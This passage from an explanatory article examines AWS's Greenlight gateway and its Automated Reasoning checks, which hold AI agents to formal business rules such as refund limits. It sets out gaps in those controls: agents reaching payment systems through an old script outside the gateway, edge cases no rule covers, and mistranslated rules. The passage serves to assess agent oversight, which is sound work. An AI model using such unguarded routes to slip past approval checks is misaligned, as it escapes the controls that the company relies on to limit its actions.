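- The permission check applies to the particular runtime and gateway that the company names. It does not establish that the agent has no route through another gateway.

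The last limit is that the protection depends on every relevant action passing through the checkpoint, says Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Infotech who also spoke to CBINEWS. This is easy to overlook in a large company. The retailer could prove that no refund leaves through its new gateway without approval while an old script still gives the agent direct access to the payment system.

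He would also ask AWS what happens when an agent tries something that no rule covers. By default, Greenlight blocks any tool or destination that the company has not approved. Unusual uses of an approved tool are harder to settle. If the retailer approves the payment tool but never considers refunds in another currency, a payment of 620 Swiss francs might pass, fail or go to a person, depending on how the rules treat the amount.

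### Consistent rules that misstate the policy

Dickson's main reservation is about translating business intent into formal rules. Many company policies are kept in folders, in the memories of a few long-serving employees, or in exceptions that nobody recorded. He says mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right.

The mistranslation of R1 in which any approval unlocks any payment is a serious error, but it makes no other rule pointless and adds no conflicts. A search for forbidden results can expose it only if somebody has separately stated that the retailer must never refund more than €500 on an order without approval *for that order*. If a language model drafts both the rule and this statement, it may leave the order number out of both, and the solver will then confirm that they agree. It is safer for a person who knows the policy to write the forbidden results,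 ideally before reading the drafted rules. This should take much less time than checking every rule, because there would be far fewer forbidden results than rules.

AWS has added several ways to deal with doubtful translations in Automated Reasoning checks, its chatbot product. If its language models interpret an answer differently, the system returns two possible interpretations instead of a verdict, and the chatbot can use them to ask the customer a question. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes links from generated rules to the original text, so that reviewers can compare the two. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes help with improving a policy and says that the quality of the results depends on how well customers define it. These features make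 errors easier to find, but a person still has to recognize them. Greenlight likewise leaves the final approval of its rules to the company.

That approval may involve several people. Bellamkonda notes that security, legal, communications and finance staff all need a say in an agent's rules and have to agree before anyone can formalize them. He also separates refund limits, which a finance department can set exactly, from instructions that a person must interpret, much like R6 on upset customers. A solver can help the departments agree by showing them a concrete case in which their rules conflict. For instance, "a faulty €620 machine whose owner is under fraud review" is easier to discuss than two formulas.

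### Evidence that the products work

AWS's case for Greenlight starts with how errors accumulate over many steps. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a keynote in which AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 repetitions leaves a success rate of about 35%. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At the same error rate, a ten-step refund would succeed 99% of the time. A rule checker would not prevent all of these errors, because an agent that refunds the wrong order for an amount under the limit may break no formal rule.

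*AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) quotes Preethi C N, who directs AgentCore at AWS, as saying that Greenlight provides "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". That is plausible for the formal rules at the gateway, given the assumptions in the documentation, but it doesn't measure how often agents follow the company's policy.

The named early users have mostly described plans. LoanLogics, which sells software for auditing mortgages, wants to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks, and to record the reason for each decision. Delta Air Lines plans to verify that its agents follow airline policies. Millward lists Accenture, PwC, Datadog and the technology consultancy Presidio among the companies that have started using the service. A Presidio executive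 said the company had been experimenting with an early version. None of these companies has reported how many conflicts Greenlight found in its rules, how many bad calls it blocked or how many legitimate ones it stopped.

There is better evidence that solvers can do this work at scale. *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that cvc5, an open-source solver, now powers about one billion automated-reasoning checks a day across AWS. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for ordinary permission rules, although searching sequences of tool calls can be much harder than checking a single request. The daily count does not show how many mistakes the checks prevented.

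Buliani and colleagues write that in a benchmark, over 99% of the answers the chatbot product marked as valid were correctly marked. If this is the test in An and colleagues' paper, Buliani and colleagues have misread the 99.4% soundness figure, since about one approval in 18 was a mistake. Buliani and colleagues also estimate that a company with 100,000 customer conversations a month would pay $80,000 for people to review them all and $13.60 for automated checks against one policy. But in An and colleagues' test, the system approved only 15% of valid answers, so a company with a similar, uncorrected policy would have to rewrite most good answers, send them unapproved or pay people to review them.
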